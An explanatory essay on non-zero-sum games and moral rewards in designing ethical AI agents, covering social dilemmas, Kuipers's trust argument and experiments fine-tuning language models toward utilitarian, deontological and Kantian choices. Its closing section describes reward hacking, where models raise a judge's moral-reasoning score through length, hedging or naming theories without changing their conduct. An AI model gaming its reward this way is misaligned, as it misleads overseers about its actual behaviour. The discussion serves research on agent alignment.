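# Non-zero-sum games and non-maximising decision rules in the design of ethical AI agents

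## Games in which everyone can gain, and how self-interested maximisers lose

An AI agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. Designers usually give the agent a score and have it choose the action it expects to score highest. This works well when the agent acts alone, but it can go wrong among other agents, human or artificial. In many situations everyone could gain, yet by each pursuing their own score, they bring about a result that all of them like less. To make agents behave ethically, some researchers change the score, others make the agent's conduct depend on how others behave, and others use decision rules that don't always choose the highest expected score.

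### Payoffs, expected utility and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in 1944. A game has players, actions open to each of them, and a payoff, or utility, to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player, and it need not stand for money. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) explains, von Neumann and Morgenstern based these numbers on preferences between lotteries. If someone finds a middling outcome exactly as attractive as a coin toss between the best and the worst, its payoff is halfway between theirs. The numbers therefore measure how much better one outcome is than another, not only which is better.

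An agent seldom knows for certain what its action will lead to. Expected utility deals with this by weighting the utility of each possible outcome $s$ by the probability of that outcome given the action $a$:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

A maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected value of a single number, such as utility. It would choose a certain payoff of 4 over a three-in-ten chance of 10 and otherwise nothing, because the gamble has an expected utility of only 3. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over lotteries are consistent in a few specified ways behaves as if maximising expected utility. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, calls expected utility theory the foundation of both economics and modern data-based AI. In AI systems, the utility function is also called a reward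 function, a value function or, with the sign reversed, a loss function.

When several maximisers meet, the best action for each depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided the players may randomise. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. A Nash equilibrium need not be Pareto efficient, and this causes most of the trouble with self-interested maximisers.

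### Where expecting the worst is sound

A zero-sum game has no such gap. In matching pennies, for example, two players, Even and Odd, each put down a penny without seeing the other's. If the coins match, Even wins Odd's penny; if they differ, Odd wins Even's. One player's +1 is always the other's −1, so every outcome is Pareto efficient and the players have no joint gain to lose.

Suppose Even shows heads with probability $p$. If Odd shows heads, Even's expected payoff is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, and if Odd shows tails, it is $1-2p$. The smaller of these two numbers is highest when $p$ is one half, where both are zero. At any other value, an observant opponent can profit. If Even shows heads seven times in ten, for example, Odd can show tails and win 0.4 pennies a round on average. Choosing the option whose worst possible result is best is called maximin, or the Wald criterion. Von Neumann proved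 in 1928 that in two-player zero-sum games maximin play is also equilibrium play. Assuming the worst is reasonable in these games because an opponent who seeks her own best result is also seeking your worst.

### Games with joint gains at stake

A non-zero-sum game is one whose total payoff depends on what the players do, so they can gain or lose together. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a version by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two soldiers with mortars guard a mountain pass. If both stay, they halt the enemy but almost surely suffer injuries. If both flee, the enemy captures them. If only one flees, he escapes and the other dies. Staying counts as cooperating and fleeing as defecting. The payoffs below have the same structure, with the row player's number first.

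| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other soldier stays, a soldier gets 4 by fleeing and 3 by staying. If the other flees, he gets 2 by fleeing and 1 by staying. Defecting (fleeing) therefore gains him 1 whatever the other does, but it lowers the other's payoff by 2. Two maximisers both defect and get 2 each, when both could have had 3 by staying. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient. The two outcomes in which only one soldier flees are efficient but unequal, so an efficient outcome need not be fair.

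In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both greed and fear give players a reason to defect. The greedy reason is that a player facing a cooperator gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. The fearful reason is that a player facing a defector gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Only fear remains in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together or either can catch a hare alone. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4. If only one does, that hunter gets 1 and the one who hunts a hare gets 3. If both hunt hares, each gets 2. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes the games by the order of their payoffs. Exploiting a cooperator yields more than mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and less in the Stag Hunt.

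If a hunter has probability $p$ of company in hunting the stag, the stag is worth $1+3p$ on average and the hare $2+p$, so the stag is the better choice only when $p$ exceeds one half. Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both equilibria, so two maximisers who doubt each other can stay at a payoff of 2 each indefinitely. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) attributes this failure to fear of a non-cooperative partner.

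The Volunteer's Dilemma has greed without fear. Suppose the power fails in a street, and the electricity company will repair it as soon as one household phones. Restored power is worth 3 to each household, phoning reduces the caller's payoff by 1, and a night in the dark is worth 0. A household should phone if it is sure that nobody else will, because it then gets 2 rather than 0, but it should wait if it is sure that somebody else will, because it then gets 3 rather than 2. It is an efficient equilibrium for exactly one household to phone, but the households need some way to decide which one. If they all reason alike, each phones with a probability that makes phoning and waiting equally good, which requires a one-in-three chance that none of the others phones. The street then stays dark about 11 per cent of the time with two households and about 30 per cent of the time with ten.

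The public goods game extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group. Ten players each hold a token worth 1 to whoever keeps it. Tokens put in a common pot triple in value, and all ten players share the pot equally whether they gave or not. Each token given therefore returns 3 to the group but only 0.3 to the giver. Keeping it is better by 0.7 whatever the others do, so nobody gives, and each player ends with 1 instead of the 3 they would each have had if everyone gave. The same thing happens with any multiplier above 1 and below the number of players.

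| Players who keep their token | Each giver gets | Each keeper gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | – | 30 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 28 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 24 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 22 |
| 10 | – | 1.0 | 10 |

A lone free rider does very well, but once there are four free riders, even they get less than the 3 they would have received if everyone had given.

These are all social dilemmas, meaning that individual incentives can lead to an outcome worse for everyone than mutual cooperation. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) lists direct defection, free-riding and coordination failure among the ways cooperation can fail, and a remedy for one may not work for another. A promise can solve the stag hunt, because a hunter who believes his partner will turn up does best by turning up too, but a soldier gains by fleeing even if he believes his comrade's promise to stay. *When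 Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that the choice of game also affects language models, with every model it covers cooperating less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game.

### Maximising and the loss of trust

In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2018) used these games to argue that robots built as self-interested maximisers would damage the society they join. A society gains resources when its members cooperate, but each partner in a cooperative effort risks that the others may contribute too little or take too much. People therefore cooperate when they trust each other, which means accepting that risk because they expect not to be exploited. On Kuipers's account, ethics and other social norms are how a society gets its members to be trustworthy.

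An agent whose utility is its own expected reward, which Kuipers says is the typical case in practice, will exploit trusting partners in such a society. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defection yields 4 against a partner who cooperates and 2 against one who defects. The agent defects against a cooperating partner and gets 4, but the partner then stops cooperating, and both get 2 from then on. Others who learn of the defection offer the agent fewer chances to cooperate. If many agents reason this way, hardly anyone is left to exploit, so even the gain from defecting disappears. The lower rows of the public goods table show the same effect.

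Much of the trust at stake is in people in general rather than in a particular partner. Kuipers (2020), in *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, gives the example of the stripe painted down the middle of a road. Drivers rely on it to keep oncoming strangers away, and in return stay on their own side even when that side is congested. A robot car that crossed the stripe whenever doing so shortened its expected journey would save a few minutes but give every other driver less reason to rely on the stripe.

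In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers (2022) attributes the maximisers' losses to the decision model rather than the arithmetic. Any decision model leaves out most of the world. A payoff matrix that counts only years in prison omits the effect of defection on trust, so an agent that maximises over it treats trust as worthless. He accepts the use of game theory where the stakes and relationships are clear, as in auctions.

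The arithmetic of the games is beyond dispute, but Kuipers relies on historical and evolutionary work by others to extend the argument to whole societies, and he offers no experiment with robots. He does have some evidence that people tend to avoid the Nash outcome when they play these games and do better as a result. An obvious objection is that ethics covers more than cooperation; many societies have strict rules about the treatment of the dead, for instance. Kuipers grants this, but his argument needs only the weaker claim that one function of ethics is to support trust.

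### Caring about others, and meeting again

A defender of maximising can answer that the problem is the payoffs, because expected utility theory allows an agent's utility to include other people's welfare. Suppose an agent values each unit of the other player's payoff at $w$ units of its own. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so it cooperates whenever $2w > 1$, or $w > 1/2$. In the public goods game, a giver loses 0.7 and the other nine players gain 2.7 in total, so a weight just over a quarter is enough.

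Kuipers himself makes a change of this kind, adding 1 to a player's payoff for cooperating, as a measure of demonstrated trustworthiness, and subtracting 1 for defecting. Applied to the payoffs used here, this gives 4 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 2 for cooperating with a defector and 3 for exploiting a cooperator. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does, so an ordinary maximiser cooperates. Kuipers answers the complaint that this is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma by saying that this is the point, because the original matrix was a bad model of the situation.

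Kuipers's doubts about richer utilities are therefore practical. In 2018 he wrote that they are difficult to implement, and he compared the task to modelling a clinical decision. Analysts have to list the possible outcomes, search the literature for probabilities, interview patients about how they value each outcome, and then check how far errors in all this would alter the answer. A car cannot do that before it brakes. Naudé describes the same difficulty in economics, where the best action becomes much harder to find once the costs an agent's action imposes on others are subtracted from its utility. Adding a bonus of 1 for trustworthiness looks easy in a two-by-two table because somebody has already labelled one action as trustworthy, but in other settings that labelling is most of the work.

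The other standard reply leaves the payoffs selfish and points out that agents meet again. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma without a fixed end, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Let $\delta$ be the weight of the next round relative to this one. It can stand for impatience, or for the chance that there will be a next round. A player who goes on cooperating collects

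$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

and a player who defects now collects 4 once and 2 in every later round:

$$4 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when $3 \ge 4(1-\delta) + 2\delta$, or $\delta \ge 1/2$. Defection gains 1 once and then loses 1 in every later round, so the threat works when the next round counts for at least half as much as this one. At $\delta = 0.8$, cooperation is worth 15 and defection 12. At $\delta = 0.3$, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 4.9, so the threat fails.

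Robert Axelrod and his colleagues studied such repeated games in the early 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a good strategy is to be willing to cooperate with anyone at first and to stop cooperating, at least for a time, with anyone who takes advantage.

Kuipers calls these results fragile. One reason is that they depend on nobody knowing when the game will end. If both players know that round 100 is the last, both defect in it because neither can be punished afterwards. Then nothing they do in round 99 can affect round 100, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The calculation also assumes the same game every time, but a robot in a city meets a different situation every few seconds, mostly with people it will never identify again. Keeping track of who did what to whom also takes a lot of knowledge and computation,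 as Kuipers notes of such approaches. Finally, repetition makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it. Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people willing to punish can stabilise potentially any norm, good or bad.

Kuipers proposes a mixed design for robots. The robot acts at once by matching its situation to stored cases and rules. Later, when there is time, it calculates whether the result was good or bad and stores the new case. Over longer periods, it distils clusters of cases into rules. The proposal is a sketch, and Kuipers lists several open research problems. One is whether a utility measure can account for effects on trust and still be fast enough for real-time decisions, so he has not ruled out a better maximiser.

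### What zero-sum thinking costs

If selfish maximising does badly where joint gains are possible, one would expect an agent that treats every encounter as zero-sum to do even worse. Adam Smith attacked the trade policy of his day on such grounds, and Milton Friedman argued that competition eliminates firms that do not behave as if they maximised profit. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) examines what happens to players who use maximin, the sound rule for matching pennies, in every game they play.

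Maximin offers little benefit in the familiar two-action games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst result is 2 for defecting and 1 for cooperating, so maximin players defect and get the same result as maximisers. In the Stag Hunt above, the worst result is 2 for hunting hare and 1 for hunting stag, so two maximin players hunt hare and get 2 each, when they could have got 4 each by hunting stag. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that when two players have two actions each, mutual maximin can never be better for both of them than every Nash equilibrium.

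A third action changes that. In the following game from their paper, the payoffs are ranks from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). The game is the same for both players, so the table gives only your payoff. Swapping the two actions gives the other player's.

| | Other plays x | Other plays y | Other plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You play x** | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| **You play y** | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| **You play z** | 8 | 4 | 6 |

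If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to play y, and each gets 5. The worst payoffs from x, y and z are 1, 3 and 4, so two maximin players both choose z and get 6 each. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player gets 4 and the other gets 3. Even an opponent who foresees z and plays the best reply, x, gets 7 while the maximin player gets 8.

Their model of an arms race illustrates the reason. Two sides have 100 units each to divide between arms and production, and each takes a share of everything produced in proportion to its arms. At the Nash equilibrium, each spends 50 on arms and ends with 50. A maximin player prepares for an opponent who puts everything into arms. Such an opponent produces nothing, so the only production to share is the player's own, and the player does best by spending less on arms, about 41 units. When both sides assume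 the worst in this way, each ends with about 59.

To see how common such cases are, Hargreaves Heap and Seven examined all 60,480 distinct symmetric games with three actions and strictly ranked payoffs. A third of these games have exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. In that third, maximin and equilibrium play coincide in 72.7 per cent of games, the equilibrium is better for both players in 23.4 per cent, and maximin is better for both in 3.9 per cent. They conclude that neither rule is always superior, and that lower payoffs give no general reason to expect zero-sum thinking to die out. They are right that maximin does not always hurt, but when the two rules lead to different play, the equilibrium is better about six times as often. When games with several equilibria are included, some equilibrium is better for both players than mutual maximin in 54 per cent of games,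 though this overstates the advantage of equilibrium play, since the players would still have to coordinate on the right equilibrium. A count of possible games also does not show how often each kind occurs in life.

A non-maximising rule can leave everybody better off, as in the arms race, but it can also keep everybody at the poor outcome, as in the Stag Hunt, so giving up maximisation does not by itself make an agent ethical.

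### What a designer can change

Hargreaves Heap and Seven set aside another sort of zero-sum thinker, the rival who wants to be ahead and so subtracts the other player's payoff from their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection then both score 0, and exploiting a cooperator scores 3. The rival maximises these altered payoffs in the ordinary way, whereas the maximin player keeps the usual payoffs but follows an unusual decision rule.

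Designers of ethical agents face the same choice, with one more option. They can keep the maximiser and change its payoffs, for example by adding a moral reward, a training signal that scores the agent's conduct by a moral standard. They can change how the agent's choice depends on other players, for example by building a conditional cooperator, which cooperates only with those it expects to cooperate, or by using a different solution concept, a rule for selecting which outcomes of a game to play or expect. Or they can change the decision function, the rule that takes an agent from its information and values to an action. An agent that accepts any payoff of at least 3 will keep cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma once both players cooperate, even though it could get 4 by defecting.

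Only the last of these changes has to produce a non-maximising rule, which here means a decision function that does not choose options by maximising the expected value of a single number. Thresholds, fixed priorities and worst-case rules qualify. A rule that maximises the expected sum of everyone's payoffs does not, even if it is unselfish. Whether every threshold or priority rule could be redescribed as maximising some specially built quantity is a separate question about the consistency of such rules.

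## Moral rewards: keeping the maximiser and changing its payoffs

The most common way to make an agent behave ethically is to keep the maximiser and either replace the game's payoff with a moral reward or add one to it. This suits reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually learns to prefer actions that bring higher rewards, so whoever writes the reward function decides which behaviour the agent is trained towards.

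### Five rewards from moral philosophy

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) turned several moral theories into reward functions and let the resulting agents learn against one another. Below, $r_M$ is the agent's own payoff in a round and $r_O$ is its opponent's.

- The utilitarian agent receives the total payoff, $r_M + r_O$.
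- The deontological agent, which follows a duty, receives −5 for defecting on an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise 0.
- The equality agent receives $1 - \frac{|r_M - r_O|}{r_M + r_O}$, which is 1 when the payoffs are equal.
- The kindness agent receives 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.
- The mixed agent receives the average of the equality reward and a kindness reward rescaled to 1.

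Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the soldiers' game above. The table omits the deontological reward because that reward depends on the previous round.

| You, other | Own payoff | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
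| Defect, defect | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A utilitarian agent gets 6 rather than 5 by cooperating with a cooperator, and 5 rather than 4 by cooperating with a defector, so it always cooperates. The kindness and mixed agents do the same. The equality agent does best by matching the other player's action. It gets the same reward from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation, because the players' payoffs are also equal when both defect, at 2 each.

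The agents learned by tabular Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for every combination of a state $s$ and an action $a$. The state here is the pair of moves from the previous round, so there are four states, two actions and eight numbers, all of which start at 0. After each round the agent adjusts one of them:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

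The bracketed term is the reward $r$ just received, plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state $s'$, minus the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.01 and the discount $\gamma$ was 0.9, so the first time a kindness agent cooperates, its estimate for cooperating rises from 0 to 0.05. The agents acted at random at first, and by the end they always took the action with the higher estimate. Tennant and colleagues ran every pairing of the five moral agents and a selfish one 100 times, for 10,000 rounds each time, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

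### What selfish agents did to moral ones

When the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents met each other, they cooperated in every run of all three games, and these pairings also gave the best social outcomes. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone and exploited all four in every run. Only the equality agent avoided this, by defecting back every time. But two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half of their runs, and an equality agent exploited the four cooperative types in 15 to 20 per cent of runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute this exploitation to unfinished learning, since longer training slowly led to full cooperation.

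In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where a free rider gets 5 and two volunteers get 4 each, the selfish learner exploited the four cooperative agents in 56 to 57 per cent of runs. A perfect maximiser would have done so every time, because free-riding on someone who always volunteers earns 5 instead of 4. In the Stag Hunt, the selfish learner defected on cooperators in up to 43 per cent of runs, although this earned it 4 and cooperating would have earned it 5. A more capable selfish agent would therefore have exploited cooperators more often in the Volunteer's Dilemma and defected on them less often in the Stag Hunt.

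The deontological agent keeps cooperating with defectors even though its rule permits it to defect back. It is never penalised for what it does to an opponent who has just defected, and it never receives a positive reward, so both of its actions keep a value of exactly 0 in that situation. It presumably cooperates because of how the program breaks ties.

The mixed agent behaved just like the kindness agent, with none of the equality agent's caution. If equality has weight $\beta$ and kindness $1-\beta$, cooperating with a steady defector gives a reward of $0.4\beta + (1-\beta)$ and defecting gives $\beta$, so the agent defends itself by defecting only when $\beta$ exceeds 5/8. In the experiments, too, it defended itself only when equality had a very high weight.

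Earlier researchers had used related rewards. A prosocial reward adds other players' payoffs to the agent's own, with a weight like the $w$ of the previous section. An inequity-averse reward, which comes from behavioural economics, subtracts something for being behind and something for being ahead:

$$u = r_M - \alpha \max(0, r_O - r_M) - \beta \max(0, r_M - r_O)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures envy and $\beta$ guilt. Against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields $4 - 3\beta$, so the agent cooperates if $\beta > 1/3$. Against a defector, cooperating yields $1 - 3\alpha$ and defecting yields 2, so the agent always defects. Enough guilt turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which the agent is safe from exploitation but two distrustful agents can still get stuck in mutual defection. Tennant and colleagues report that this protection did not carry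 over to richer games, where the inequity-averse agents in 2018 work by Edward Hughes and others were open to exploitation when they met agents of other types.

### Acting as if everyone did the same

Instead of counting other people's payoffs, an agent can ask what it would get if everyone acted as it does. The economists Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, studied agents who mix this concern with self-interest. If $\pi(x,y)$ is the payoff from playing $x$ against someone who plays $y$, the utility of *homo moralis* in a two-player game is

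$$U(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

The degree of morality, $\kappa$, runs from 0, where the agent is purely selfish, to 1, where it does what would be best if everyone did it. The latter is in the spirit of Immanuel Kant's demand that people act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) interprets $\kappa$ as the probability that each other person would switch to the same action, and *homo moralis* values its actions as though this were so. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes that this has much the same effect as magical thinking, the false belief that one's own choice alters the other player's. *Homo moralis* need not hold that belief, because it only has to care about what would happen if others made the same choice.

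In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth $3(1-\kappa) + 3\kappa = 3$ and defecting is worth $4(1-\kappa) + 2\kappa = 4 - 2\kappa$. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth $(1-\kappa) + 3\kappa = 1 + 2\kappa$ and defecting is worth $2(1-\kappa) + 2\kappa = 2$. In both cases, cooperation is better exactly when $\kappa > 1/2$. The agent's choice therefore doesn't depend on what it expects its partner to do. When $\kappa > 1/2$, it cooperates even with known defectors, so it is as easy to exploit as the utilitarian.

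An agent that puts weight $w$ on the other player's payoff also starts to cooperate at $w = 1/2$, but the two kinds of agent differ in other games. In the power cut with two households, light is worth 3 to each and phoning reduces the caller's payoff by 1. A utilitarian who is sure that the neighbour will phone doesn't phone, because one call gives a total of 5 and two calls only 4. A fully Kantian household ignores what the neighbour is likely to do and chooses the probability of phoning, $p$, that would be best if both used it. Its expected payoff is then $3(1-(1-p)^2) - p$, which is highest at $p = 5/6$. Two such households are left without light about 3 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for selfish ones, and get an average of 2.08 each instead of 2. Households that could agree on a single caller would average 2.5.

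Alger and Weibull arrived at *homo moralis* by asking which preferences survive evolution when agents cannot observe each other's preferences. They found that a mixture of selfishness and morality survives, with a stable $\kappa$ that depends on how strongly agents tend to meet others of their own type. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) explains that the stable value is zero under random matching. A designer can set $\kappa$ directly, but if people copy whichever agents earn the most, the theorem suggests that the moral weight will last only where moral agents mostly deal with each other.

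### Moral rewards for language models

In *homo moralis* and the Q-learners, the moral standard is explicit. Language models usually acquire their values less directly, from people's ratings of their answers. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) instead fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma2-2b, a small open language model from Google, with the utilitarian and deontological rewards. The model played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for 1,000 training episodes, mainly against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move. The prompt contained the payoff table and the previous moves but labelled the actions "action1" and "action2", so that the model could not just recall textbook answers. Each player scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 4 and the other player 0.

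The model trained on the game's payoffs learned to defect. This was short-sighted, since steady cooperation with tit-for-tat yields 3 per round, while steady defection yields only 1 after the first round. The model trained with the deontological reward almost entirely stopped defecting on partners who had just cooperated, and the one trained with the utilitarian reward reached mutual cooperation. Models that learned to defect before switching to a moral reward halfway through training partly unlearned the selfish strategy, and in later tests they played much like models trained with moral rewards from the start.

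A fourth reward combined the game's payoff with a penalty of 3 for defecting on a partner who had just cooperated. Defecting always gains 1 in this game, so with the penalty it loses 2 after the partner cooperates and still gains 1 after the partner defects. A maximiser that looks one round ahead therefore plays tit-for-tat. The trained model came close to this. It defected about half the time overall but avoided defecting on cooperators. A moral reward can thus produce an agent that defends itself, provided the moral rule depends on the partner's conduct and the reward still includes the agent's own payoff.

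Another approach leaves the rewards unchanged. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to account for how their partners learn, and reports higher joint payoffs and resistance to greedy opponents. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) has the agent model its opponent for the same purpose.

Tennant and colleagues also tested their models on four other games with new labels. The deontological models still hardly ever defected on a cooperator, and mostly did defect after a defection, unlike the Q-learner with the same rule. The utilitarian models cooperated in every game. In one of the new games, both players get 4 if they both "defect" and only 1 if they both "cooperate". A real utilitarian would aim for the total of 8, but the models kept choosing the action that could yield a total of at most 2. They had learned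 a habit that maximised the total in the training game, and they kept to it in a game where it did not.

In further checks, the models' choices depended a lot on labels and layout. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two original labels, each model kept choosing its familiar label, so the selfish model looked moral and the moral ones looked selfish. When the prompt described a similar dilemma without payoffs, such as whether to clean a shared flat or wait for the flatmate to do it, the choices were closer to random, though they still leaned in the direction of each model's training.

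### Teaching GPT-4o to be homo moralis

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used worked examples instead of rewards. They calculated what *homo moralis* with $\kappa = 0.5$ would do in 400 versions of a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the reasoning and the answers. They fine-tuned a second copy on 400 answers by a purely self-interested agent.

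The sequential game removes some of the weakness of *homo moralis*, because a strategy can now be conditional. Suppose everyone follows the rule "cooperate first, return cooperation, and answer defection with defection". Nobody then defects first, so answering defection with defection lowers nobody's payoff in this imagined world, and it protects the agent from real defectors. The trained moral agent behaved roughly like this. It cooperated 98 per cent of the time as first mover, 89 per cent in reply to cooperation and 6 per cent in reply to defection. The self-interested agent never cooperated as second mover.

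GPT-4o had cooperated about as often before any training, so the training mainly added sensitivity to the payoffs. In one version of the game, both players get 45 if the second mover returns the first's cooperation, but if the second mover defects, they get 90 and the first gets 10. If everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each would average 50, so a Kantian has reason not to return cooperation. The moral agent returned it only 32 per cent of the time here.

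Lu and colleagues also estimated which utility function best fitted each agent's choices. The moral agent's estimated $\kappa$ was 0.41, near the target of 0.5, but its guilt weight was 0.44 when the target was zero. The self-interested agent's $\kappa$ was 0.17, and its target was also zero. Training had moved the models in roughly the intended direction but had not given them the intended utility functions.

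The discrepancy grows in new settings. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. *Homo moralis* should accept any offer that beats a refusal, yet the moral agent accepted an offer of 15 only 2 per cent of the time, even though refusing left it with 10. In a pricing game between two firms, the moral agent set lower prices than the other models when the prompt hinted at collusion, and it priced below the competitive level when the prompt stressed competition. Lower prices would benefit customers, but the formula implies higher ones, because a firm that considers what it would earn if both firms charged its price has a reason to charge more. The model seems to have learned a general idea of decent behaviour along with the calculation, or instead of it.

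Other results were closer to the intended behaviour. In dilemmas where a self-driving car must sacrifice either passengers or pedestrians, both trained agents favoured saving more lives. The self-interested agent became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be the passengers, while the moral agent's willingness did not change.

### From games to dilemmas in prose

Most moral choices come without a payoff table. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on short descriptions of dilemmas with two options, such as whether to help a dying parent end her life. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, had labelled the option that utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics would favour. The trained model received 3 points for choosing the option that fitted its assigned theory, lost 1 for the other option and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It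 also earned 0.3 for each word typical of the theory, up to a maximum of 2. Because of this cap, a wrong choice that uses the theory's vocabulary earns at most $-1 + 2 = 1$, less than the 3 for a correct choice that uses none of it.

Training used 119 dilemmas and testing used 50 others. Each of the three theories gets an alignment score, which measures how well the model's choices fit that theory compared with the other two. The three scores add up to 1.

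| Theory trained for | Score before | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

Some of what the utilitarian model learned clearly transferred to new dilemmas. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through training and then fell, and virtue training produced no improvement. The scores are less impressive than they look because An and Du used results on the test dilemmas to choose the best checkpoint from training. The score of 0.964 also does not mean that 96 per cent of choices were utilitarian, since the scoring formula magnifies differences between theories. Choices were scored against a single language model's assessment of what each theory requires.

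*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) extended the approach to larger models, with 8, 9 and 27 billion parameters, again training them in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some received the game's payoff plus a moral reward for their actions, and others the payoff plus a score that a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave to their moral reasoning. On 30 short stories with four possible actions each, the largest model's average ethical fault fell from 0.048 to 0.035 with the action reward and to 0.032 with the reasoning reward, on a scale where 0 is best. It also kept to ethical choices much better when its prompt told it to adopt an unethical persona, although it still sometimes played the role. A random reward brought no such gain. But the same training cut the model's accuracy on ETHICS, a standard test of moral judgment, from 78.0 to 66.5 per cent, because it changed the model's answers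 to yes-or-no questions about right and wrong.

### Weights, loopholes and memory

The designer of a moral reward has to choose numbers, and small differences in them can reverse an agent's behaviour. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, *Homo moralis* always defects with $\kappa = 0.49$ and always cooperates with $\kappa = 0.51$. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. It falls to one third in the version used to train Gemma, where mutual defection gives 1 and a betrayed cooperator gets 0, so an agent with $\kappa = 0.4$ would cooperate there but defect in the standard game. Whether a fixed penalty works depends on the payoffs too. A penalty of 3 for betraying a cooperator is enough when betrayal gains 1, but if all payoffs were ten times larger, the agent would still gain by defecting, so the designer has to know the size of the payoffs in advance. For a utilitarian reward, the designer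 also has to know or estimate everyone else's payoffs, whereas the deontological penalty requires only a record of the partner's last move.

A maximiser will also exploit any gap between the reward and what the designer meant by it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) also treats it as a hazard of optimising agents in social dilemmas. Rewards for moral reasoning are especially vulnerable because a model can change its words without changing its conduct. Singh found that the judge gave a two-billion-parameter model nearly the same score every time, so training encouraged ethical talk but gave no guidance on action. Larger models received more informative scores, but they could still learn to raise those scores through length, hedging or naming moral theories, or by adopting the judge's moral leanings. Nobody had checked the judge against human moral opinion.

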